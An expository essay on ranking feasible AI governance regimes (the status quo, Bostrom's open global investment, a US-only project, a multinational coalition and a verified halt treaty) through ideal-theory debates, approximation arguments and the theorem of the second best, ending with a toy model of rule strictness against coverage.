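# How to rank feasible AI governance regimes when no ideal regime is reachable

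## The question and the regimes being compared

AI governance concerns who may build advanced artificial intelligence, under what rules, and who enforces them. Much of the writing on it is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task humans can, more cheaply. Many writers on AGI governance expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow soon after. Their proposals range from leaving development to private companies to banning it by treaty. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a dozen aims that such proposals pursue, including democratic oversight, national security, safety and free enterprise, and observes that no structure can fully achieve them all.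 People therefore have to choose among imperfect options and need a way to rank them.

Suppose an advocate thinks that a fair and competent world body, in which every country has a say, should oversee advanced AI. The advocate has a year's campaign budget and two options that look attainable. The United States government could take over AGI development and run it as a national project, or private companies could keep building AGI under strict regulation. Which should the advocate back?

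Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason against holding out for the ideal instead of backing either regime. It argues that global democratic governance would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and that pushing hard for it could prevent shared projects of any kind and leave the US to proceed alone. Bostrom similarly argues that current power-holders and funders would have little incentive to accept a project run by the United Nations. Both recommend rival schemes, so their arguments deserve somewhat less weight. But the obstacle they describe, that the leading state would have to give up its lead, does not depend on the merits of those schemes.

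Another answer is to pick whichever option more closely resembles the world body. A national project seems closer because it is public and, in a democracy, answerable to voters. Bostrom disputes this because an American project would exclude about 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence, whereas anyone with money to invest could buy shares in a listed company. The advocate therefore can't immediately tell which option is closer to the ideal, and the closer one may not be better.

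A *governance regime* is the whole arrangement of owners, rules, monitors and enforcers under which people develop and use advanced AI. A law is only part of a regime, so two governments with the same licensing law would have quite different regimes if only one had the staff to enforce it. The *ideal regime* is the one that would be best, by a stated set of values, if every regime were feasible. The ideal depends on those values, so someone who cares most about avoiding catastrophe may not want the advocate's world body.

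A *feasible regime* is one that identifiable actors could create and sustain, starting from current conditions. Bostrom likewise asks that the relevant actors be willing to adopt a structure and that it hold together while the technology changes the world around it. The *status quo* is the mix of laws, company policies and competition that continues if nobody changes anything. It always belongs in the comparison because doing nothing is always possible.

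We can *rank* regimes, or order them from better to worse by the stated values, in two ways. The *worth of a regime* is how good it would be if it were in place. The *worth of pursuing a regime* is the expected result of trying to bring it about, including the chance that the attempt fails and what would happen then. If Forethought is right about where a failed push for a world body would lead, that regime could rank first on worth and last on worth of pursuing.

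### Three jobs for an ideal

If the ideal is out of reach, its purpose may be unclear. The philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most later argument on the subject, thought we have to work out what a perfectly just society would be before we can deal systematically with injustice in actual societies. Philosophers have since distinguished three uses Rawls made of the ideal: as a benchmark, a target and a gauge.

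A *benchmark* is a standard for comparing arrangements. On Rawls's view, existing institutions are unjust to the extent that they depart from the ideal without sufficient reason. Our advocate would use the world body as a benchmark, marking the national project down for leaving out most countries and the companies down for answering to shareholders.

A *target* is a long-term destination. Here the advocate wants to know which option would let people reach the world body later, and that may depend on details that have little to do with how much the option resembles it now. One such detail is whether the founding arrangement expires. Forethought wants any multinational AGI project to run under an explicitly interim agreement that members must renegotiate after a set number of years. It argues that people will design a better permanent arrangement once they have thought longer and have advanced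 AI to help them. A project with that clause might bear little resemblance to the world body and still help people reach it. A regime could also look much like the ideal at first and then become impossible to reform.

A *gauge* helps settle which means are permissible. Rawls is less explicit about this role, which appears mainly in his discussion of civil disobedience. Some of the means discussed in AI governance are harsher than civil disobedience. Forethought considers whether the countries that make essential chip-making equipment might threaten to withhold it until the United States agrees to a shared project. Other writers would let states bomb a data centre as a last resort.

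We can leave the gauge aside, because two people can agree on which regime is best and where it should lead, yet disagree about whether anyone may use threats to get there. The choice between the national project and the regulated companies depends on the ideal as a benchmark and as a target. An ideal that nobody could ever achieve can still serve as a benchmark, but it is harder to make sense of as a target, although moving towards it might do some good. Critics of Rawls, notably the economist Amartya Sen, deny that anyone needs an ideal to compare arrangements.

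### The five options

Forethought names three main alternatives to its own plan for a multinational AGI project: a US-only government project, private enterprise with regulation, and a global project led by the UN. The UN project is close to the advocate's ideal, so this report treats it as out of reach and leaves it out of the comparison. The five regimes compared are the multinational project, the US-only project, regulated private enterprise, the status quo, and a treaty under which nobody builds AGI for the time being.

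The status quo, as of December 2026, is private development under a thin layer of binding rules. The shareholders of a handful of companies own the leading systems, and the companies decide what to train and when to release it. In June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier version had allowed 90 days. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that three departments were to design the scheme and that a classified test of hacking ability would determine which models it covers. Officials finalised the scheme in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House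 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Five developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) also have agreements to share models with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

Nobody can compel a company to take part in the federal testing scheme, and enforcement in the United States falls to state governments and export officials. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. The federal Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside verification.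 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors was still reworking it at the end of November. The roundup adds that Democrats have won both chambers of the next Congress and that the states may move faster than Congress. China and the European Union have rules of their own.

Bostrom proposes regulated private development open to investors worldwide, which he calls "open global investment". One or more companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. Control need not be proportional to ownership. Bostrom sketches share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, and suggests that companies might sell the shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The company could decline to build something, and its host government could forbid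 it. The government would enforce the rules through ordinary regulation, and would promise not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes. The company could also place data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

Bostrom writes that the status quo "already roughly approximates this model". The proposal adds easier entry for foreign investors, firmer guarantees against seizure and stronger corporate governance. Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one favoured company or several. The advocate's regulated companies match the version with several, which is also closer to the status quo. Bostrom also leaves open how strict the regulation should be, from today's level to a public-private partnership, so "well regulated" is the advocate's addition to the model.

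In a single-state project, a government owns and funds the AGI effort. The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the atomic bomb. The executive branch makes the decisions, subject to whatever legislative oversight is possible under secrecy. As Bostrom recounts, only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. The government also enforces the rules. It polices its own project, can shut down or absorb domestic competitors, and can use export controls and diplomatic pressure abroad. A single-state project can be hard to distinguish from private development, because a government can steer a company very closely without owning it, as the US does with its arms makers. The clearest difference is that a state project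 has no outside owner who could refuse an order.

The coalition project is modeled on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network and gave members votes largely in proportion to their investment. The philosopher William MacAskill set out a version for Forethought in January 2026 with nine founding countries. These are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their place in the chip supply chain. The United States holds 52% of the equity and the other founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% is for sale to other governments, companies and individuals. Votes follow equity, except that only countries may vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions,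 such as which principles to build into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to publish the trained model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

The two-thirds rule might not prevent the United States from reaching the threshold alone. All the founders together hold 67%, just above two-thirds. But if companies and individuals bought the whole 23% on sale, and the project counted only countries' votes, the American share would be 52/77, or about 68%. The United States would then still need the founders' separate consent, but the draft treaty text at the end of MacAskill's note omits that requirement.

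Private companies would build the AI under contract. Member countries would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training) unless the project approves. Non-members that keep to the same limit would get a share of the profits and access to the AI, while those that don't would lose all AI-related trade. The safeguards against the United States would be physical. Half the computing capacity would sit in other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the engineering allows, each founder would also hold one piece of the encrypted model, which could be unlocked only if six founders agreed.

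Under a verified international halt, nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks the default path will probably end in human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the coalition project's limit and less than developers had already used for some models by 2025. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let a smaller run produce a more dangerous system.

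The treaty regulates where chips are and what they run more than who owns them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. An Executive Council decides by consensus. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body that coordinates monitoring. Enforcement begins with inspections and sanctions and extends, as a last resort, to sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities, including those of countries that never signed.

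Because inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus, either of the two powers could block an inspection on its own soil. They are restrained mostly by each other. Both keep their own intelligence services monitoring compliance, and either may take protective action on credible evidence, with the council reviewing whether that action complies with the treaty. The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues would lift it once researchers had, among other things, a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and propose to build up to it in stages.

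## Ranking by resemblance and ranking by direct comparison

An advocate whose ideal is a world body for AI can rank the five regimes in two ways. The first is by *descriptive resemblance*, which is how many observable features a regime shares with the ideal, and to what degree. In an *approximation argument*, the advocate concludes that one regime is better than another because it resembles the ideal more. The second way is *direct comparison*, in which the advocate estimates what each regime would lead to and ranks the regimes by those results, without measuring how far any of them is from an ideal.

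### The approximation argument, step by step

People who rank by resemblance seldom write out their reasoning. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, reconstruct it in a form that fits any kind of ranking, from cars to societies. The reasoner first chooses a set of *relevant properties*, R, the features that seem to affect how good an option is, based on the reasoner's values. Suppose the advocate picks two properties of the world body: governments, not private owners, control development, and people or governments outside the leading country share in that control. The coalition project has both, since only countries vote and there are nine founders. A US-only project has only the first. Open global investment has only the second, since private owners keep control but foreigners can buy voting shares.

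The reasoner then compares the options by these properties. If the ideal has every relevant property in full, Hammerton and Patra's rule for this step (their Heuristic 1) is in effect that regime X is closer to the ideal than regime Y if X has all of Y's relevant properties to at least the same degree, and at least one that Y lacks or has to a lesser degree. By this rule the coalition project is closer to the world body than either of the others. But the rule can't rank the US-only project against open global investment, because each has a property that the other lacks. Hammerton and Patra give the example of two societies with equally free presses, where one holds elections but forbids protest and the other allows protest but holds no elections. Neither counts as closer to a society that has both. The rule also can't settle the advocate's original choice between a national project and regulated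 companies, for the same reason.

Counting matches to break the deadlock would misapply the rule. Hammerton and Patra discuss a car buyer, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Goodin, whose ideal is a new silver Rolls-Royce. A new silver Ford matches it in age and colour, while a year-old black Mercedes comes closer in luxury. The Ford matches on two properties out of three, but the rule still ranks neither car above the other. If luxury matters most, they advise removing age and colour from R, which puts the Mercedes ahead. The advocate could likewise keep only shared control across borders, which would put open global investment ahead of the US-only project. That ranking would rest almost entirely on a judgement about which property matters more, rather than on resemblance.

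To turn similarities into a ranking, the reasoner must also decide which end of the scale is better. A reasoner who has an ideal can put the options closest to it at the top. One who doesn't can rely on the belief that each property adds value by itself (Heuristic 2). For example, a doctor sends a patient two bottles of pills for two unrelated complaints, and the patient loses the instructions. The patient doesn't know the best treatment but may reasonably assume that taking both kinds of pill is better than taking one, and that taking one is better than taking none. Hammerton and Patra point out that even a reasoner who has an ideal must judge how each property contributes to value.

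The last step goes from the ranking by resemblance to a ranking by value. The whole argument has this form:

1. The relevant properties are R.
2. Comparing the options by R shows which are more similar to which.
3. These similarities give a ranking by resemblance. (If the reasoner is using an ideal, an extra premise names it.)
4. For any three options, given their order by resemblance, the probability that their order by value is the same is α.
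5. Therefore the options' order by value is their order by resemblance.

When α is 1, the argument is deductive, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In Hammerton and Patra's example, a foundry makes gold coins, biscuits and triangles whose price depends only on their weight, so ranking them by weight also ranks them by price. When α is below 1, the premises only make the conclusion probable. Among pieces of gold jewellery, the heavier piece usually costs more, but fine workmanship can make a lighter piece more expensive, so α is fairly high but less than 1. It is very low for a mixed lot of a newly minted coin, an 1837 sovereign, an intricate modern necklace and a plain bangle that Princess Diana wore on the night she died, because weight is a poor guide to their prices.

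Three options can be ordered in six ways, so guessing would give an α of about 0.17, and an α of 0.5 would be informative. But a longer ranking can be less reliable, because α applies to only three options at a time. A ranking of five is right only if the top three and the bottom three are both in the right order. If α is 0.8, each group has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so the chance that the whole ranking is right is between 60% and 80%.

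Hammerton and Patra conclude that approximation arguments are not fallacious in principle, but they can go wrong at any of five points: the choice of R, the facts about the options, the comparison, the ranking by resemblance, or the size of α. For AI governance, the size of α is the hardest to establish. A jeweller can estimate how well weight predicts price from years of sales, but there are no past AGI regimes to learn from. As Bostrom notes, no international governance organisation runs a frontier AGI effort, and no national government is publicly known to run one. An advocate must therefore estimate α by reasoning about what each feature does. Hammerton and Patra expect α to be high when more of each property always means more value and there is no *interaction*, meaning that the value of one feature doesn't depend on whether another is present. To check those conditions, the advocate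 would have to study causes and effects, which ranking by resemblance seemed to make unnecessary.

### How the wording of a feature changes the ranking

A count of shared features depends on how one describes them. Suppose the advocate lists three features of the world body: public ownership, accountability to voters and international inspection. The US-only project has the first two and the verified halt has only inspection, so the national project leads by two to one. But the draft treaty for the halt provides for monitored data centres, inspectors' approval of large training runs and visits to suspect sites. If the advocate lists two of these in place of "international inspection", the regimes tie. If the advocate lists all three, the halt leads by three to two, although neither regime has changed.

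*The Problem of the Second Best* (Räikkä 2000) raises this difficulty for the economists' theorem that, when one feature of an ideal is unattainable, the best attainable option need not keep the others. Räikkä calls the theorem description-sensitive. In a note, he imagines someone who believes that the most effective way to reach social justice is to promote civil liberties and build a welfare safety net. It makes no difference whether we ask this person to do those two things or to promote social justice in the most effective way, yet the programme counts as two items under the first description and one under the second.

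Hammerton and Patra's rule avoids the simplest version of this problem because it requires one regime to match or beat the other on every property, so listing a property three times changes nothing. But describing the regimes in more detail can still remove a ranking. Two regimes may both have "inspection", and one may also have public ownership, which puts it ahead. If the regime with public ownership allows only site visits and the other allows only checks on training runs, each has something the other lacks, and the rule no longer ranks them.

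A defender of ranking by resemblance can reply that options should be compared on the features that make the ideal good. Hammerton and Patra imagine an ideal salad of walnuts, Italian dressing, radicchio and ricotta. One cook replaces the radicchio with endive and the ricotta with cottage cheese, while another keeps the radicchio but leaves out the cheese. The salad without cheese shares more ingredients with the ideal, but the one with substitutes tastes more like it. Hammerton and Patra conclude that the comparison should use properties of taste, such as creaminess, rather than ingredients.

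Ranking governance regimes by resemblance can give different results depending on which feature is compared. A national project is closer than a company to the world body in being publicly owned, but Bostrom's figures suggest that a company may be closer in how evenly the world's people share in it. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone holds an equal amount and approaches 1 when one person holds everything. It would be about 0.96 for a US project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, while Bostrom estimates that it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The gap is narrow, the estimate for shares is rough, and a small shareholder may have much less influence over a company than these figures suggest. Still, they are enough to show that "public" and "widely shared" can favour different regimes. To choose between these features, the advocate has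 to know why the world body seemed attractive.

### Moving towards an ideal type

Bostrom also uses an approximation argument. He treats open global investment as an *ideal type*, a model in its full form, which existing arrangements can match more or less closely. He calls the regime very imperfect, so "ideal" here does not mean best. Because the status quo already roughly matches the model, he suggests that anyone who favours it may have reason to move closer to it and, perhaps more importantly, to resist proposals that lead away from it, such as nationalisation.

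The advice to move closer also depends on each step making things better even if the remaining steps never follow. That is plausible for some steps, such as easier entry for foreign investors, which would spread the profits more widely whatever else happened. It is more doubtful for a guarantee against seizure, which without strong regulation would take away one of the government's ways of restraining a reckless company. Bostrom also expects wide ownership to help keep the guarantee in force, since powerful shareholders at home and abroad would lose money if a government broke it. A guarantee made while few people own shares might therefore not last.

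It can also be unclear which changes would bring a regime closer to the model. In the version with a single company, Bostrom suggests that the government might hold back competitors and let the favoured company buy them. Neither measure applies in the version with several companies. A merger of the leading AI companies would therefore bring a regime closer to one version of the model but further from the other.

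Resisting every move away from the model requires a much stronger premise, that regimes unlike the model are worse than the status quo. The coalition project differs from the model in an important respect, because only countries can vote. It might still be better than today's arrangements, and its difference from open global investment is no evidence either way. Bostrom also compares regimes directly. When he concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence over an AGI company, he asks "compared to what?" and answers that they would probably have even less under a US-only project or a privately held American company. This comparison supports his proposal better than the status quo's resemblance to the model does.

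### Comparing regimes directly

For a direct comparison, the advocate lists the feasible regimes, including the status quo, and states the values that matter. The advocate then estimates how well each regime would serve those values in actual conditions and ranks the regimes, leaving two unranked relative to each other if the evidence doesn't show which is better.

Amartya Sen argues for comparing options directly, on the grounds that an ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking them. *Against Ideal Guidance* (Wiens 2014) summarises his argument. An ideal isn't necessary because we can establish that Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. It isn't sufficient because the actual world departs from the ideal in many ways, and there are many scales for measuring those departures. The advocate has this trouble with the US-only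 project and open global investment, because a complete description of the world body would not settle which of its features matters more.

Sen's critics have replied that something can be useful without being necessary or sufficient. A guidebook to Argentina, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pleasant trip there, but travellers still find it useful. David Wiens accepts this reply and argues for a stronger conclusion, that political ideals are uninformative about what to aim for in unjust or otherwise non-ideal conditions. On his account, people start from basic values such as liberty, equality and security, add assumptions about what is feasible, and should follow the principles that best serve those values under those assumptions. An ideal is the result of doing this with favourable assumptions. Someone facing less favourable facts can apply the same values to those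 facts directly. If the advocate favours the world body because it would prevent catastrophe and give everyone a say, they can rank the feasible regimes without referring to it, by comparing how likely catastrophe would be under each regime and how many people would have a say.

Wiens has since narrowed the claim. *Against Ideal Guidance, Again* (Wiens 2023) accepts that Eva Erman and Niklas Möller's criticisms of the original argument are "largely correct". It now argues that ideals are uninformative for certain purposes, which leaves open that they may help with others. In a 2025 book, Wiens proposes that models of idealised societies can help people interpret their concepts. The advocate might imagine the world body in detail to work out what "having a say" means, and then compare the feasible regimes without referring to that body.

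Wiens gives a separate argument for judging case by case in *Assessing Ideal Theories* (2015). Drawing on the second-best theorem, he argues that while an ideal remains out of reach, we can't tell in advance whether a step towards it is an improvement. To find out, we have to study causes and compare the step with the alternatives. In *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory* (2011), Wiens describes one way to organise such a study, which he calls institutional failure analysis. It starts from something that is going wrong and looks for an arrangement that would avert it. In American AI policy, an analyst might start with the problem that companies can decline to have their models tested. A licensing law, a state takeover and a halt would each address this differently, and the analyst would ask which would work and what new problems each would bring.

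### Objections to direct comparison

Direct comparison requires a great deal of information. Oba (2024), who defends careful approximation as a default in *Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?*, objects that judging every option afresh takes a lot of resources and that existing institutions continue unchanged in the meantime. Because AI is advancing month by month, that delay could be harmful. An advocate with an ideal would at least know which option to consider first.

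A defender of direct comparison can reply that it takes less information than this suggests. The advocate needs to know only how the regimes differ, so if two of them would keep the same export controls, the effects of those controls can mostly be left out. One regime may also be so much worse than another that a rough estimate is enough. Ranking by resemblance requires less information only for someone who already has good reason to think that α is high, and there is no record of AGI regimes from which to learn that. Oba's point is stronger as advice about where to begin. With hundreds of possible reforms and a few months to study them, it makes sense to look first for those that resemble the ideal in the ways that seem to matter, then compare the few that remain directly.

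Oba also objects that case-by-case judgement can produce inconsistent advice, such as introducing a universal basic income in one period and abolishing it in the next. In AI governance, the advocate might recommend private development this year, nationalisation next year and a return to private ownership after that. Some such reversals would be correct responses to new facts, but others would do harm, because foreigners won't buy shares in a company that its government may soon take over, and countries won't give up their own AI projects for a treaty that may not last. A direct comparison can include this harm among the results of each option, and it goes wrong only if it ignores people's memory of earlier decisions.

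The most serious objection is that a series of improvements can end at a *local optimum*, an arrangement that is better than anything close to it but worse than something further away. The philosopher John Simmons uses the image of a climber who always goes uphill and may finish on a minor peak. He argues against Sen that if the aim is to reach the highest mountain, we need to know which one it is. Berg (2019) gives a policy example in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*. Some scientists have considered scattering iron filings in the ocean to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. Most people choosing between two otherwise similar societies would prefer the one without iron in its oceans. But Berg argues that we should use the iron if it turned out to be the best way of dealing with climate change.

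The iron example is less damaging than it seems. If the iron works, one society has a cooler climate, so the two aren't otherwise similar. The person who rejected the iron compared the wrong pair, and a better comparison would include what happens later. The list of options matters too. Each small step from today's regulation towards a coalition might make things worse, for instance if allies gained vetoes before anyone had worked out how to make decisions quickly. Someone who considered only small steps would then stay with private companies, but they might prefer the finished coalition project if they compared it with the status quo, even after counting the drawbacks of the transition.

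Berg concedes that the goal guiding a long series of reforms need not be a complete ideal, and she accepts Sen's point that people won't agree on one. She suggests that people agree on some concrete features of the ideal without agreeing on the theory behind them. Direct comparison requires even less agreement. Bostrom favours a very different regime from the one in the draft treaty, but people on both sides could agree that one regime is better than another without settling what perfect governance would be.

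Looking further ahead does bring back the information problem, since forecasts of what a regime will become are much less reliable than descriptions of what it is now. But this problem affects anyone who plans for the long term, and it doesn't favour ranking by resemblance. An advocate who can't predict where the coalition project would lead can't tell whether it would lead to the world body.

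## Why the regime closer to the ideal can be worse

A host wants to serve red wine, which all the guests prefer to white, but there isn't enough red for everyone. A blend of the two is closer to red than white is, at least in colour and contents, but the guests may well prefer plain white. Hammerton and Patra adapt this example from Amartya Sen, who uses it to show that the option most like the best one isn't always the second best.

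Two examples adapted from the philosopher David Estlund show one reason why resemblance to the ideal can mislead. One patient has a sprained ankle and dry eyes, and the doctor prescribes a rub and eye drops. If the pharmacy has run out of drops, the patient should still use the rub. Another patient is prescribed pill A for a dangerous heart condition and pill B to reduce pill A's debilitating side effects. If the pharmacy has run out of pill B, taking pill A alone may be worse than taking nothing. For both patients, using one remedy is closer to the ideal of using both than using neither is, but the advice differs because only the heart pills interact.

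Taking just one pill would be safe if the principle Estlund calls *Superset* were true. Suppose a set of conditions is valuable when all of them hold. According to Superset, an option that meets every condition a rival meets, and at least one more, is better than the rival. The heart patient is a counterexample, so Superset is not true in general. Estlund calls it a fallacy to rely on Superset when ranking options that lack some of the conditions.

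The problem also arises when different people control the parts. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) imagines two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die painlessly without an operation, will live if Slice cuts and Patch stitches, and will die in agony if Slice cuts and nobody stitches. If Patch has gone golfing, Slice should not cut. Similarly, Estlund argues, justice may require a society to build certain institutions and comply with them, but if people won't comply, it may be better not to build them. The society still ought to do both, so the ideal isn't wrong, but it doesn't follow that the society ought to do one without the other.

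Hammerton and Patra accept the counterexamples but think Superset describes only some of the reasoning that goes wrong. Superset concerns conditions that an option either meets or doesn't, but people also reason from degrees, for example by assuming that stricter rules are closer to the ideal and therefore better. Superset also makes every approximation argument deductive, so one exception refutes it, even though resemblance to the ideal might still be a good guide most of the time.

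### The theorem of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general theorem about falling short of an ideal. Economists already knew that, under demanding assumptions, perfectly competitive markets produce a *Pareto efficient* result, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that when an economy doesn't meet those assumptions, as real economies don't, making as many markets competitive as possible can be the wrong policy.

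Wiens illustrates the problem with an economy that produces apples, bananas and coconuts. A pound of apples costs $3 to produce and sells for $3. A coconut costs $1.50 to produce, but a monopolist restricts the supply and charges $3. At those prices people will swap a coconut for a pound of apples, although the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of that pound. People would therefore be better off with more coconuts and fewer apples. If nobody can break the monopoly, the theorem implies that keeping the prices of apples and bananas in line with their costs may not be the best policy.

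Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the proof from its economic setting. Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts of n different things, let F be their overall value, and let G = 0 describe the limits on having them together, such as a budget. The best combination makes F as large as those limits allow. To find it, we subtract λG from F, where λ measures how much value a slightly looser limit would add, and set the derivative for each amount to zero:

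Fᵢ − λGᵢ = 0

Here Fᵢ is the extra value from a little more of thing i, and Gᵢ is how much of the limit it uses up. Dividing the condition for i by the condition for n removes λ:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

The left side is the rate at which we could swap the two things without changing the overall value. The right side is the rate at which we can swap them within the limits. If the rates differed, as they do for apples and coconuts, some swap would increase the overall value. At the ideal, therefore, the two rates are equal for every pair.

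Now suppose that something prevents us from meeting the condition for things 1 and n, so that

F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1.

This is a second constraint, and we give it a multiplier of its own, μ. The multiplier on the original limit also changes, so we call it β. The new conditions are

Fᵢ − βGᵢ − μHᵢ = 0,

where Hᵢ is the effect of a little more of thing i on the new constraint. Dividing as before gives

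Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (βGₙ + μHₙ).

This matches the old condition only if the constraint doesn't lower the best achievable outcome (μ = 0) or the H terms happen to cancel, which they generally don't. Each thing now matters both for its own value and for how it tightens or loosens the constraint.

Suppose an AI safety agency divides $90 million among research, inspections and enforcement, and the value of its work is the product of the three amounts in millions. The ideal split is $30 million each, for a value of 27,000. A new law then caps inspection spending at half of research spending. If the agency still funds research and enforcement equally, as in the ideal, the best it can do is spend $36 million on each and $18 million on inspections, for a value of 23,328. Spending $40 million on research, $20 million on inspections and $30 million on enforcement raises the value to 24,000. Research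 should now get more than enforcement because each extra dollar for research allows the agency to spend another 50 cents on inspections.

Abolishing a tax can also do harm when another tax has to stay. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, calculates the effects in a simple economy with three goods, where the government can't remove a 10% tax on one of them. The ideal has no taxes, but with that tax in place, the best tax on a second good is 4.8%. If the second good is already taxed, abolishing its tax makes people better off only if the tax is above 9.8%. Abolishing a 7% tax would therefore make people worse off, even though it would bring the economy closer to the ideal.

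### The limits of the theorem

Lipsey and Lancaster proved that the best attainable option does *not necessarily* keep the remaining conditions of the ideal. Hammerton and Patra criticise Robert Goodin for attributing to Lipsey and Lancaster the stronger claim that the second best is necessarily unlike the ideal. Lipsey and Lancaster encouraged this mistake by writing that a second-best optimum is "achieved only by departing from all other optimum conditions", which, as Wiens points out, is more than they proved. The name "second best" can also mislead, because it refers to the best attainable option, which might rank 47th among all conceivable options.

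The theorem has less force when value and costs are *separable*, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one quantity alone. The H terms are then zero for everything outside the pair whose balance the obstacle upsets, so the ideal balance among those other things stays the same. The agency's case has this form if we take logarithms, which doesn't change the order of the options. If the agency had a fourth task that counted in the same way, that task and enforcement should still get equal funding. The problem disappears if the features also don't compete for a budget. When value is g(x) + h(z) and x and z can vary independently, the best x maximises g, whatever z is. Wiens reports that economists consider separability a very restrictive assumption for an economy with thousands of products.

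Wiens argues that the theorem's proof concerns the conditions that describe an ideal, not the favourable circumstances the ideal assumes. Philosophers have often applied the theorem when those circumstances don't hold, which Wiens considers a misreading. Suppose someone designs a worldwide licensing system on the assumption that governments report their data centres honestly. If governments lie, the theorem alone doesn't tell us to abandon licensing. It applies only if some condition of the ideal goes unmet, whether because of the lying or for another reason.

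Wiens argues that the theorem can affect principles that say how to balance one value against another, though many philosophers have thought it affects only the choice of policies and institutions, not the principles behind them. In his model, the worth of a society is its freedom times its equality times its security, and the three can't all be high at once. Wiens concludes that if the society can't strike the ideal balance between freedom and security, it should also give up the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even though it could still keep that balance.

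Wiens's example doesn't quite support this. With the functions Wiens chose, both ideal balances reduce to the same equation, in which freedom equals twice the square of equality times security, so a society that breaks one balance also breaks the other. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this example. If we treat the agency's three budgets as amounts of three values, the agency can keep the ideal balance between research and enforcement, but doing so is still a mistake.

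Wiens also distinguishes an obstacle to the right balance from a cap on one quantity. If the law had capped inspections at $20 million, research and enforcement would still deserve equal funding, at $35 million each, because a cap changes only the condition for the quantity it limits. Wiens concludes that the theorem gives reason to expect surprising departures from the ideal only when an obstacle upsets a balance.

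This distinction matters for AI governance because many of the obstacles are caps. For example, a treaty may reach only the countries that sign it. But even if the theorem doesn't apply, copying the ideal isn't safe. The agency should keep the *rule* of funding research and enforcement equally, but not the ideal *amount* of 30 for each. An advocate who knows the ideal regime usually knows its settings, such as how strict its rules are, and those settings may be wrong once something else is missing.

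### Strict rules with partial coverage

Suppose two features determine how good a governance regime is. One is the strictness of its safety rules, x, and the other is their *coverage*, z, the share of relevant AI development that the rules reach. Both run from 0 to 1. Let the value of the regime be

10xz − 10x²(1 − z).

The first term is the protection the rules provide where they apply. The second is the harm caused when development moves to developers the rules don't cover. This harm grows with the square of strictness, assuming that light rules drive away little work and heavy rules drive away much more. The numbers are invented.

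With full coverage, nobody can escape the rules, so the second term is zero and the ideal is full strictness, with a value of 10. If coverage is stuck at 0.5, the value becomes 5x − 5x². Full strictness then scores 0, the same as having no rules, while half strictness scores 1.25. If coverage is below 0.5, full strictness is worse than no rules.

To find the best strictness x for a given coverage z, we set the derivative with respect to x to zero, which gives x = z/(2(1 − z)). This reaches 1 when coverage is two-thirds, and full strictness is best again from there on.

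| Coverage | Best strictness | Value at best strictness | Value at full strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −6 |

At half coverage, the regime with full strictness is worse than the less strict one, even though it is closer to the ideal by any reasonable standard. It has the same coverage and is stricter, so it is also closer under Hammerton and Patra's rule for comparing options. Moving towards the ideal on strictness can therefore make the outcome worse, while extra coverage always helps in this example as long as there are some rules.

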